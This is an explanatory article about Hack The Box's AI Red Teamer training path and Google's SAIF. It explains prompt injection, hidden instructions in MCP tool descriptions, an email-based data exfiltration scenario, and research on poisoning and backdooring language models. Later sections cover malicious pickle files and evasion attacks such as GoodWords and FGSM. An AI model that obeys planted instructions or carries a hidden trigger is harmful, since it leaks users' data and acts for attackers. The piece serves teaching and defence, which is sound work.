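# Hack The Box Academy's AI Red Teamer Path, Developed with Google

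## What is the AI Red Teamer path, and what part did Google play?

The AI Red Teamer path is an online course that teaches security professionals to attack and defend AI systems. Hack The Box (HTB), a cybersecurity training company founded in 2017, launched it with Google on 27 January 2025. Its twelve modules follow a fixed order, starting with the basics of machine learning, moving on to attacks on language models, training data and classifiers, and ending with defences. Since April 2026, HTB has also offered a practical exam, the HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE), to take after the path.

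Hack The Box (HTB) is best known for providing machines and networks that members can legally break into for practice, alone or in contests. In December 2025, the company reported over 4 million members and 1,500 enterprise and government customers. The path runs on HTB Academy, its course platform. Each Academy module mixes text with hands-on exercises and ends with a skills assessment. There is no time limit or grade, but learners must complete every exercise to finish a module.

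### What "red teaming" means here

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as a realistic attacker would, with the owner's permission. In *Introduction to Red Teaming AI*, HTB's course author vautia distinguishes it from two more limited kinds of assessment. A vulnerability assessment is mostly automatic. A scanner checks an organisation's machines and produces a ranked list of known weaknesses, which usually nobody tries to exploit. In a penetration test, people try to exploit weaknesses to find out how far each one would let an attacker get. They work within an agreed scope and a fixed period, often on an isolated copy of the system so that ordinary users notice nothing.

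Most of those limits don't apply to a red team exercise. The team imitates a real attacker with a specific goal, such as reaching sensitive data, and tries to stay hidden from the defenders. It may send phishing emails or enter the building. The exercise can last for months and tests staff and procedures as well as software.

vautia prefers this last kind for machine learning systems, partly because many advanced attacks on models take longer than a penetration test allows. The other reason is scope. A machine learning system is an assembly of parts, weaknesses often arise where the parts meet, and whoever draws the boundary of a penetration test can easily leave one of those joins outside it. Take a chatbot with permission to send any query it likes to a company database. Testers who look only at the chatbot will find that it sometimes gives odd answers, and testers who look only at the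 database will find nothing wrong with it. The danger, that an odd answer deletes the customer records, lies in the connection.

The point about scope is a good one, but a longer penetration test with a wider scope would also address it. Doing so doesn't require stealth or phishing, and HTB's descriptions of the twelve modules don't mention either. In the path's title, "red teamer" mostly means someone who knows how to attack AI systems.

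AI developers also use the term "red teaming" for testing whether a model is itself dangerous, even if nobody has broken into anything. Bozdemir, a researcher at the security company HackerOne, reported in *DEF CON 33* on a talk that Monica Carranza and Chang Mou of Google's red team gave at that hacker conference in 2025. They divided AI red teaming into adversarial testing, adversarial simulation and capabilities testing. Capabilities testing usually means finding out what a model can do, such as whether a new frontier model could plan a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. At the same conference, Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee argued that exercises called red teaming can differ so much in their threat model, testers, tools and access that their results have little in common.

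The path trains people for security testing. It typically covers attacks by an outsider on a working application, such as a customer chatbot or a malware detector, that harm its owner or users. It comes closest to safety testing in the part of one module that covers hate speech campaigns and misinformation. An employer who needs someone to judge whether a frontier model would deceive its developers will need to look for different training.

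### Google's Secure AI Framework

HTB describes the path as aligned with the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Google's guidance on the risks to AI systems and the controls against them. According to Google's *Why SAIF?*, the company introduced SAIF in 2023 as a public version of the framework it uses to secure its own AI. Google intends it for any organisation that builds or uses AI products, with executives using it for an overview and engineers as a technical reference. Google treats security as one part of responsible AI and covers fairness, interpretability and safety elsewhere, so SAIF and the path have much the same scope.

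For a course on attacks, the most important part of SAIF is its map of fifteen risks. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters an AI system's life cycle, where it comes to light and where someone can reduce it. One of these risks is prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. On the map, this risk is inherent in the model, because instructions and data reach it mixed together. It comes to light when the model handles input, and developers can reduce it by filtering inputs and outputs and by training the model to resist it.

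Google's *Risks* page also lists controls for each risk and assigns them to those who train models, those who build products on them, or both. Only the trainers handle data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that a model learns something wrong. The product builders handle unintended actions by an AI agent, and both groups handle prompt injection. A tester who files a finding under the right risk can therefore also tell the client which controls to consider and who should implement them.

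*Prompt Injection Attacks*, by vautia, aligns with SAIF only in its labels, classifying the attacks under two SAIF risks and two entries in a similar list from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses. The module on applications and systems, vautia's *Attacking AI*, goes further, and its public overview discusses five of the fifteen SAIF risks under nearly the same names Google gave them, including "Rogue Actions" and "Model Reverse Engineering".

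The course also divides an AI system into four components, much as SAIF does:

- **Model:** the program that turns inputs into outputs, together with its weights, the numbers it acquired in training.
- **Data:** the sources, the cleaning and the final training set.
- **Application:** everything that connects users to the model, from websites and mobile apps to plugins and agents.
- **System:** the code, storage, hardware and deployment machinery underneath.

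Google's *SAIF risk map components* page uses the same division but calls the fourth part infrastructure. That part covers nearly the same things in both versions, including training code, storage and deployment. The modules on prompt injection and language model outputs deal with the model, the module on data attacks deals with the data, and a single module covers both application and system. The parts are not fully separate, since an attacker who gets into the storage, for example, can poison the training data or steal the model.

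Google has since extended SAIF to AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions through other software. Google (2025) presented SAIF 2.0, with guidance on the risks of agents and the controls against them, in a paper on applying SAIF in its cloud. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* helps security staff work out which risks apply to their own agents. In September 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry project, announced that Google had donated SAIF data to it, including a risk map that the coalition will keep updating. HTB has therefore aligned its path with a framework that keeps changing. The path has no module devoted to agents, but they come up in the module on applications and systems. That module also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data.

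### From the first modules to twelve

Only the first modules were ready at launch. One learner earned Hack The Box's *AI ninja* badge, the reward for completing the path, on 30 January 2025, three days after launch. The seventh module, on applications and systems, followed at the end of August, when HTB advertised it in its Instagram post *Be careful who you trust* (2025). At that point the path had 124 sections, the short units that make up each module.

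Hack The Box must have completed the path between the end of August and November 2025. Its announcement, *Full AI Red Teamer Job Role Path now available*, is undated, but its *AI Red Teamer* page showed all twelve modules and 230 sections by November. A badge earned in early 2025 therefore required far less work than one earned in 2026.

| Module | Sections | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of AI | 24 | Medium |
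| Applications of AI in InfoSec | 25 | Medium |
| Introduction to Red Teaming AI | 11 | Medium |
| Prompt Injection Attacks | 12 | Medium |
| LLM Output Attacks | 14 | Medium |
| AI Data Attacks | 25 | Hard |
| Attacking AI – Application and System | 14 | Medium |
| AI Evasion – Foundations | 12 | Medium |
| AI Evasion – First Order Attacks | 23 | Hard |
| AI Evasion – Sparsity Attacks | 28 | Hard |
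| AI Privacy | 21 | Medium |
| AI Defense | 21 | Medium |

An evasion attack changes the input of a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. The path's three modules on these attacks have 63 sections in total, compared with 26 in the two modules wholly about attacks on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate text in reply to a prompt.

HTB's plan for the path seems to have changed somewhat. In *The complete list of Q1 2025 releases and updates* (2025), HTB listed nine topics for the path, most of which have a clear successor among the twelve modules. For example, "Exploiting AI Outputs" became LLM Output Attacks, and the topic on guardrails, the filters that check what goes into or comes out of a language model, became part of AI Defense. A single topic called "Model Attacks" probably grew into the three evasion modules. Data attacks were not on the list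 but now have 25 sections.

"AI Supply Chain Attacks" was one of the nine topics, but no module has that name. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from elsewhere, such as a software library or a ready-made model. HTB still advertises supply chain risks as part of the path, and two modules cover related material. The data module covers attacks that end in running the attacker's code, and the module on applications and systems covers tampering with deployment. A team worried mainly about downloaded models may want to check those two modules before buying the path.

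The path has not grown since. Hack The Box launched the exam in April 2026 with *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026), which still gave the number of modules as twelve. In autumn 2026 Hack The Box's *Changelog* recorded a new module on AI and penetration testing, but it belongs to a different path, which teaches testers to use AI agents to attack ordinary web applications.

In its launch announcement, Hack The Box (2025) said the path was for penetration testers and red teamers who want to move into AI, engineers who develop models, and developers who build applications on them. It also called the path a great starting point for any professional interested in the subject. That description is generous, since HTB itself rates the course as hard, but the first two modules, with 49 sections, teach the basics of AI before covering any attacks.

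The path costs 970 "cubes", HTB's credits, and returns 210 as the learner completes modules, for a net price of 760. When it had seven modules, it cost 470 and returned 110. Learners can instead subscribe to HTB's Silver Annual plan, which includes the whole path and an exam voucher, and companies can get both through its enterprise plans. The exam announcement gives no price in money for any of these.

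### What Google contributed

Google had an obvious interest in such a course. It set up a dedicated AI red team, and in a 2023 report it defined the team's mission as simulating attackers who target AI deployments. Daniel Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, explained why the existing team was not enough in a Help Net Security interview that year, *Google’s AI Red Team*. He said that attacking machine learning takes deep knowledge of the technology, and that people who can both break into systems and poison models are hard to find. The path is meant to train such people. By March 2026 Google Cloud was describing joint operations by the AI team and the traditional one, which it justified by saying that real attackers take whichever route is easiest. HTB makes a similar argument about scope.

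The evidence for what Google did is thin, and most of it comes from HTB and its partners. HTB has written since the launch that it developed the path in collaboration with Google. HackerOne, which has run a contest with HTB, named "Google's red teamers" as the collaborators. The closest thing to a statement from Google is the conference talk by Carranza and Mou, which suggests that Google did more than lend its name. Bozdemir reported from the talk that their team had partnered with HTB to help people enter the field, and that the path was meant to reflect the team's years of experience.

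The launch announcement does not describe how Hack The Box (HTB) and Google divided the work, and it quotes nobody from Google. HTB credits the modules on red teaming, prompt injection, and applications and systems to vautia, with no co-author from Google. Hack The Box's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2026) promised experts from Google and HackerOne for an April 2026 webinar but did not name them. In August 2026, Fabian's *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026) discussed the future of the job without mentioning HTB. It focused on attackers who use AI agents and advised red teams to build attacking agents of their own.

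Google's red team probably advised on what the path should cover and HTB wrote it, but neither company has publicly confirmed this. HTB attributes only the curriculum to the collaboration, not the exam, so it would be a mistake to treat the COAE as a Google credential. The companies are also connected through HTB's enterprise platform, which HTB says Google uses.

In a December 2025 press release, Hack The Box (HTB) called itself the "first and exclusive upskilling provider" to align with SAIF. "First" is wrong unless "provider" excludes Google. Google Cloud's course *Introduction to Security in the World of AI* teaches security leaders to develop a strategy based on SAIF and awards a badge. It was online by October 2024, three months before HTB launched its path. Google Cloud also offers the course on Coursera, with a certificate.

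The word "exclusive" is no more justified, because Google published SAIF for anyone to use and then gave parts of it to an industry coalition, so any training company can align a course with it. HTB could have defended a narrower claim more easily, since its course hardly competes with Google's. Google's is a one-hour introduction for managers with no prerequisites, while HTB's has 230 sections and has learners carry out the attacks.

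## What does the path teach about attacks on language models and their applications?

Three modules cover attacks on language models and the software around them: Prompt Injection Attacks, LLM Output Attacks, and Attacking AI – Application and System. The last module, AI Defense, covers the same attacks from the defender's side. Much of the material is ordinary web security with a language model added. In *Retex*, his account of taking the path and its exam, Belt wrote that this part "felt like home" after a career in offensive security. Prompt injection has the least precedent in older software.

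### Prompt injection

An application built on a language model usually sends the model a single block of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the request concerns, such as a web page or an email. David C explained the danger in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the tool to approve the CV, the model may follow that sentence as if the developer had written it.

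Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types text into a web form and the database behind it runs part of that text as a command. (SQL is the usual language for querying databases.) Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no such mechanism, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Google Cloud has called prompt injection "the new SQL injection", but it was comparing how easy the attacks are, so Google Cloud and David C don't really disagree.

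The module teaches direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document, email or website that the application will later process, so the attacker may not need access to the application, and the user is usually the victim. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developers trained it to avoid, such as producing unsafe content. Google counts it as a type of prompt injection, although the term describes the attacker's goal rather than how the text reaches the model.

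A learner's review of the whole path, *Hack The Box Academy*, adds that the module covers reconnaissance and tools for automating the tests. Automation is useful because, as vautia points out, the same prompt can produce a different response each time. A tester can therefore conclude very little from one failed attempt.

From the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, vautia assigns two entries to the module, LLM01 Prompt Injection and LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure. For the second, the module concentrates on leaks caused by a badly written or manipulated prompt.

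OWASP published a new edition in August 2026. The table lists the main risks in these three modules, their position in each edition, and the closest SAIF risks.

| Risk in OWASP's list | Module | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Closest SAIF risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection Attacks | 1 | 1 | Prompt Injection |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Prompt Injection Attacks | 2 | 2 | Sensitive Data Disclosure |
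| Improper output handling | LLM Output Attacks | 5 | 10 | Insecure Model Output |
| Excessive agency | Application and System | 6 | 3 | Rogue Actions |
| Unbounded consumption | Application and System | 10 | 6 | Denial of ML Service; Model Reverse Engineering |

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full 2026 order. The overviews of the first two modules use the 2025 numbers, so a tester who writes "LLM05" in a client's report should add the year.

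For the new edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP thinks this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but practitioners may instead be overrating the risk. The experiments below are better evidence that the weakness is real, though they can't measure how often criminals exploit it.

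### Attacks through the model's output

vautia, in *LLM Output Attacks*, starts from the rule that developers should treat a model's text as untrusted, because they have no direct control over it. The rule matters most when another program interprets that text. If a web page displays an answer without encoding it, a script inside the answer can run in the reader's browser, which is cross-site scripting. If an application pastes the answer into a database query, the result can be SQL injection. Pasting it into a system command can let an attacker run commands on the server.

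Developers use decades-old defences against these attacks. They encode text before displaying it, use parameterised queries, and validate anything that will reach a command line. A developer who would never put a stranger's comment into a page unencoded can easily forget to encode a chatbot's answer, because it seems to come from the company's own software. Attackers usually make the model produce the hostile text through prompt injection, so a tester often needs techniques from both modules for one finding.

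The same rule applies to function calling, where the model outputs a function's name and arguments and the application runs the function. The module also covers how to extract confidential information from prompts. It deals only with text, although vautia notes that models handling images, audio and video give attackers more options.

A language model's output can do damage even without an attacker. The model may hallucinate, producing false statements that look credible, or it may write insecure code that nobody reviews. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP moved misinformation from ninth to seventh place in 2026 and ranked it among the top threats by number of incidents. OWASP is concerned about false output that people, automated workflows or agents act on. It advises developers to ground answers in authoritative, current sources and to have claims verified before anything acts on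 them.

The module ends with abuse, such as using a model to run a hate speech campaign or generate misinformation. Encoding the output doesn't help here, because the harm comes from the message readers receive. The module therefore covers detecting and limiting such campaigns and, according to *Hack The Box Academy*, case studies of safeguards and legislation.

### The application and the system around the model

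The third module extends the attacks from the model to everything connected to it. The most important risk it covers is probably excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs. The model can then do serious harm if an attacker manipulates it or if it makes a mistake. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP recommends giving an agent as few tools as possible and limiting each tool's functions and permissions.

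An outsider can also copy a model without breaking into anything. The attacker sends it thousands of questions, records the answers, and trains another model on the pairs. Google gives the real example of Alpaca 7B, which Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning an existing model on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Limiting how often each user can query the model makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a patient attacker can spread the queries over time or over many accounts.

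The same limits help against denial of service, in which an attacker uses so much computing power that other users can't reach the model. But a few queries may be enough. Google describes "sponge examples", inputs designed to make the model use as much time and energy as possible, so developers also need to cap the resources each request can use.

The module's system risks would be familiar to cloud administrators. Badly configured storage can expose training data, users' conversations, passwords or the model itself. Access controls and collecting less data reduce that risk. In deployment tampering, an attacker changes a model's behaviour by altering the code or systems that put it into service, without touching its training. Google's example is a set of critical flaws in TorchServe, a widely used tool for running models, which let attackers execute their own code. Google recommends tooling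 that is secure by default. Patching quickly is just as necessary, since vautia warns that known flaws anywhere from the operating system to the machine learning software can lead to a full takeover.

### Vulnerable and malicious MCP servers

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection between their model and each service, such as a chat system or a file store. With MCP, the application uses one protocol to communicate with a set of servers, each of which handles a particular service. Each server gives the application descriptions of its tools. The application passes them to the model, which can then request a tool by name.

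A vulnerable MCP server is a legitimate product with a security flaw. *Model Context Protocol*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, describes servers that store passwords and access keys in plain text files that any user of the machine can read. Standard practices, such as using a credential manager and setting strict file permissions, fix this. According to *Hack The Box Academy*, the module combines MCP with classic flaws such as SQL and command injection, which are also flaws of this kind.

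The operator of a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which reaches the model before anyone has used the tool. Asking the user to approve each tool call therefore comes too late, because the model may already be following the hidden instructions when it uses a different, legitimate tool. Trail of Bits also describes a server that sends the whole conversation history to its operator when certain words appear.

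Fixing bugs won't help against a hostile server operator. Trail of Bits recommends its own free tool, which records a server's descriptions at first use and requires a person to approve any later change. This protects users if a server turns hostile after installation. It is less effective if the server was hostile from the start, so the tool also scans for suspicious text, and users still need to choose servers carefully.

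### A hostile email, step by step

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email and can query the customer database. An outsider sends an employee a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to find customer records and send them to an outside address. The employee then asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail.

1. **The message enters the prompt.** An outsider's text has crossed into the place where the assistant gets its instructions. A filter may catch it, but least privilege is the better control. David C recommends a rule under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Outsiders can't query the database, so the assistant couldn't either while it summarised their mail, and the attack would end here.
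2. **The model requests customer records.** The request crosses from the model to the database. The application should run it with the employee's own permissions, as Google Cloud advises for agents generally, so that the assistant can't reach more than the employee can. It should also validate the output by accepting only a few fixed kinds of query. Parameterised queries are no protection if the model writes the entire query, because the hostile part is then the command itself.
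3. **The model drafts a message to the outsider.** The records are about to leave the company. Here the best control is human approval, with the employee seeing the recipient and the full contents before anything goes out. A check for customer data in outgoing messages gives some protection if the employee approves without reading.

The third control matters even if the second works, because an employee may be entitled to see the records that the outsider wants. Human approval can fail because people who approve dozens of messages a day tend to stop reading them. Trail of Bits also shows that attackers can hide text from a person at a terminal while leaving it visible to the model.

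David C would also have the company log the assistant's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because failed calls can reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. But vautia counts logs full of sensitive data as a vulnerability, so the company would have to protect the logs as well as the database.

After the first step, none of these controls depends on recognising a hostile message. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP likewise tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. *New Learning Module* announces a separate Hack The Box module on agents that teaches this principle by having learners write the surrounding code and enforce safety there instead of in the prompt. The module is not among the path's twelve, although the path's learners need it.

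### Guardrails and adversarial tuning

AI Defense covers two ways to make a successful injection less likely. One is guardrails, which sit outside the model. *Hack The Box Academy* lists several types, starting with checks on individual characters and on known bad phrases. These checks are predictable and take little compute, but David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a request. Other guardrails use a second AI model to judge the text. They can catch new wordings, but they also make mistakes.

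Adversarial tuning changes the model itself. Developers collect jailbreak attempts, pair each one with a suitable refusal, and train the finished model further on the pairs to make refusals more likely for similar attempts. This needs powerful hardware, but learners can complete the module without running the training. Hack The Box's *Master AI Privacy and Defense with two new Academy modules* says that learners combine both methods in layers.

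Training a model to refuse is better suited to stopping jailbreaks than indirect injection. Attackers typically use jailbreaks to get output the model should never produce. In an indirect injection, the text hidden in an email may contain an ordinary instruction, such as to forward a file, which would be fine if it came from the user.

### How much the defences help

In October 2026, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues) tested AI agents on 40 realistic computing tasks, with hostile instructions planted in the files and other material the agents would come across. Over 26,220 undefended runs with 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The agents openly refused in at most 1% of runs with every model.

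The researchers then tested defences on five fairly small models, using tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Guard model (Llama Guard) | 44.0% |
| Guard model (Qwen Guard) | 43.8% |
| Rewording outside text before the agent reads it | about 42% |
| Labelling outside text as data | about 26% |
| Telling the agent repeatedly to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

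The guard models did poorly, probably because they were designed to detect harmful chat, not instructions hidden in files. Repeating the rules worked far better, but it also raised one model's task completion rate by 42 percentage points and lowered another's by 17. The attacks were fixed in advance, so 14.3% may be too optimistic for an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The closest test of adversarial tuning used versions of Meta's Llama models that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. In a separate comparison, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one. That is a large improvement, but about one attack in thirteen still succeeded against the larger model.

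Nguyen and colleagues tested two systems that restrict what agents can reach, and neither measurably reduced successful attacks. This seems to count against the advice to restrict agents' access, but the agents in the study did everything by typing free-form commands, and the researchers had to adapt both systems to that setup. They warn against applying the result to other versions of these systems. An assistant with three narrow tools is much easier to restrict than one with a full command line.

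Human attackers still succeed against stronger models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it, though contestants had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation.

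Even an attack with a low success rate per attempt is a risk if the attacker can keep trying. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

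Newer models do better on some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, calls Claude Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. But the gap between Opus 4.6's two results shows how much a model's robustness depends on where it runs, so a client needs tests of its own application as well as the developer's scores.

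## What does the path teach about attacks on training data and machine learning models?

Five modules, nearly half of the path, cover machine learning models of all kinds, including the classifiers that sort email or detect malware. They are AI Data Attacks, the three AI Evasion modules and AI Privacy. AI Defense adds adversarial training, the main defence against evasion.

In *AI Evasion*, HTB course author PandaSt0rm separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. An attack during training requires access to the training data or the software that processes it, and the damage usually lasts until the developers retrain the model. Anyone who can send inputs to a finished model can try to attack it, for example through evasion or prompt injection. Careful control of the training data protects against poisoning but does little against evasion, because even a model trained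 on perfect data can misclassify a hostile input.

### Poisoned training data

Label flipping is the simplest way to poison data. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate", so an attacker who changes enough labels makes the model misclassify new examples. Random flips make it less accurate on every class. The module also teaches a targeted version, in which the attacker might relabel only one family of malware as harmless, so that overall accuracy hardly drops. Developers can catch both attacks by having someone relabel a sample of the data, or by searching for examples whose labels differ from those of very similar examples.

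Checking labels doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as poisoning by an attacker who has no control over the labels. The attacker instead changes the examples, for instance by altering a photo of a dog so that people still see a dog but the model processes it much like one particular photo of a cat. A model trained on enough of these altered photos puts the boundary between the classes in the wrong place and classifies that cat photo as a dog.

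In a backdoor attack, also called a trojan, the attacker teaches the model to misbehave only when a trigger appears. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues showed that a sticker could make a poisoned model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker has to control part of the training data and later get the trigger into an input. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

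Defenders can act at several stages, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Before training, they can remove suspicious examples, and during training they can limit the influence of unreliable ones. After training, they can use a small set of clean data to look for a backdoor or remove it with further training. The methods used after training need access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet doesn't have.

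Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. They matter for datasets such as LAION-400M, which is a list of web addresses of images, not the images themselves. An attacker who takes over a few of those addresses can swap the images after the curators have looked at them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the dataset this way, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60. If the curators publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, anyone downloading the dataset can reject images that have changed, but this won't catch images that were already poisoned when the curators saw them.

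### How much poison a large model needs

Language models learn mostly from public web text, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote normally without the phrase and produced gibberish after it.

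A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned already trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

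Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, though, and the models trained from scratch had not gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its account of the study, Anthropic left open whether the finding would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive the later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger looked like an ordinary file path, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. A rare string of characters planted in outside text worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even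 with the largest model. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

This experiment used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents contained. But the attack still worked some of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. An attacker who wants harmful actions instead of gibberish may therefore not need vastly more text, although the attack is less reliable at that amount.

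*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) seems to suggest otherwise about model size. Researchers planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The type of attack probably explains the difference. Later training contains many answers that can correct a general bias, but it is unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger, so it leaves the backdoor in place.

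All of these models are far smaller than today's best. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into a training set, however few they need. This is much easier when a company fine-tunes a model on support tickets or customer feedback, because outsiders write that data.

### Harmful code in saved model files

A model file can do damage before anyone uses the model. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) explains that a pickle file contains instructions that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. An attacker can add instructions, which then run with the permissions of whoever loads the file. These instructions might attack that person's computer or quietly change the model so that it harms its users later.

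*Hack The Box Academy* lists a related technique in the module, tensor steganography, which hides a program in the model's weights. A model can have millions of weights, and small changes to the last digits of each barely affect its predictions, so there is plenty of room for the program. The hidden program can't run by itself, so the attacker also needs something to extract and start it. A pickle file can do both when it is loaded.

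The usual defence is a file format that can't contain instructions. *Data Poisoning & Training-Time Attacks*, a chapter of an online course, recommends safetensors, which the model-sharing company Hugging Face created. A safetensors file holds only the weights and some descriptive data, so loading it doesn't run code. Scanning pickle files for harmful instructions is less reliable. One scanner chose which files to check by their extensions, so it missed a harmful file with an unusual extension, even though the machine learning library PyTorch would still load the file. The scanner's developers have since fixed this.

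A safe file format doesn't prevent poisoning, because the file can still contain a backdoored model. Buyers and testers should also check where a model came from. A digital signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but buyers and testers still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

### The GoodWords attack

The evasion modules start with spam filters, where the arithmetic is easy to follow. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how spammers could get past a filter by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. The path's GoodWords attack is based on their work.

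A naive Bayes filter treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. It keeps a running total called the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of spam divided by the probability of legitimate mail. A total of zero means 50%. Each word *w* adds

ln( P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate) ),

which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail. The filter is "naive" because it ignores how words relate to each other. A few words from a business email count in the sender's favour even if they make no sense next to an advert for pills.

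As an illustration, suppose a message has log-odds of +3.0 of being spam, and the spammer knows some words that are five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Adding one of these words changes the log-odds by ln(0.2) = −1.61.

| Harmless words added | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.00 | 95% |
| 1 | +1.39 | 80% |
| 2 | −0.22 | 45% |

If the filter blocks anything above 50%, two words get the message through. Many operators would set a higher threshold to avoid losing real mail, and at 90% a single word would be enough.

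In a white-box attack, the attacker knows how the model works inside and can look up the best words for getting past the filter. In a black-box attack, they can only send messages and see how the filter responds. The module teaches learners to carry out a black-box attack with a limited number of queries by building a list of likely words, using earlier results to choose the next test, and trying small combinations. Limiting queries and hiding exact scores slows the attacker down. The filter's owner can also cap how much harmless words count in a message's favor, though some legitimate messages with a few suspicious words will then go to spam.

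### Attacks that use the gradient

Attackers can do something similar to neural networks, although these have no list of good words to look up. Instead, attackers use the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight or input value would affect the model's error. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the error, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error.

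Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It changes an input in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

- **x** is the original input, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and **x′** is the altered one.
- **L** is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is compared with the correct label.
- **∇ₓL** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises.
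- **sign** keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero).
- **ε** is the most that any pixel may change.

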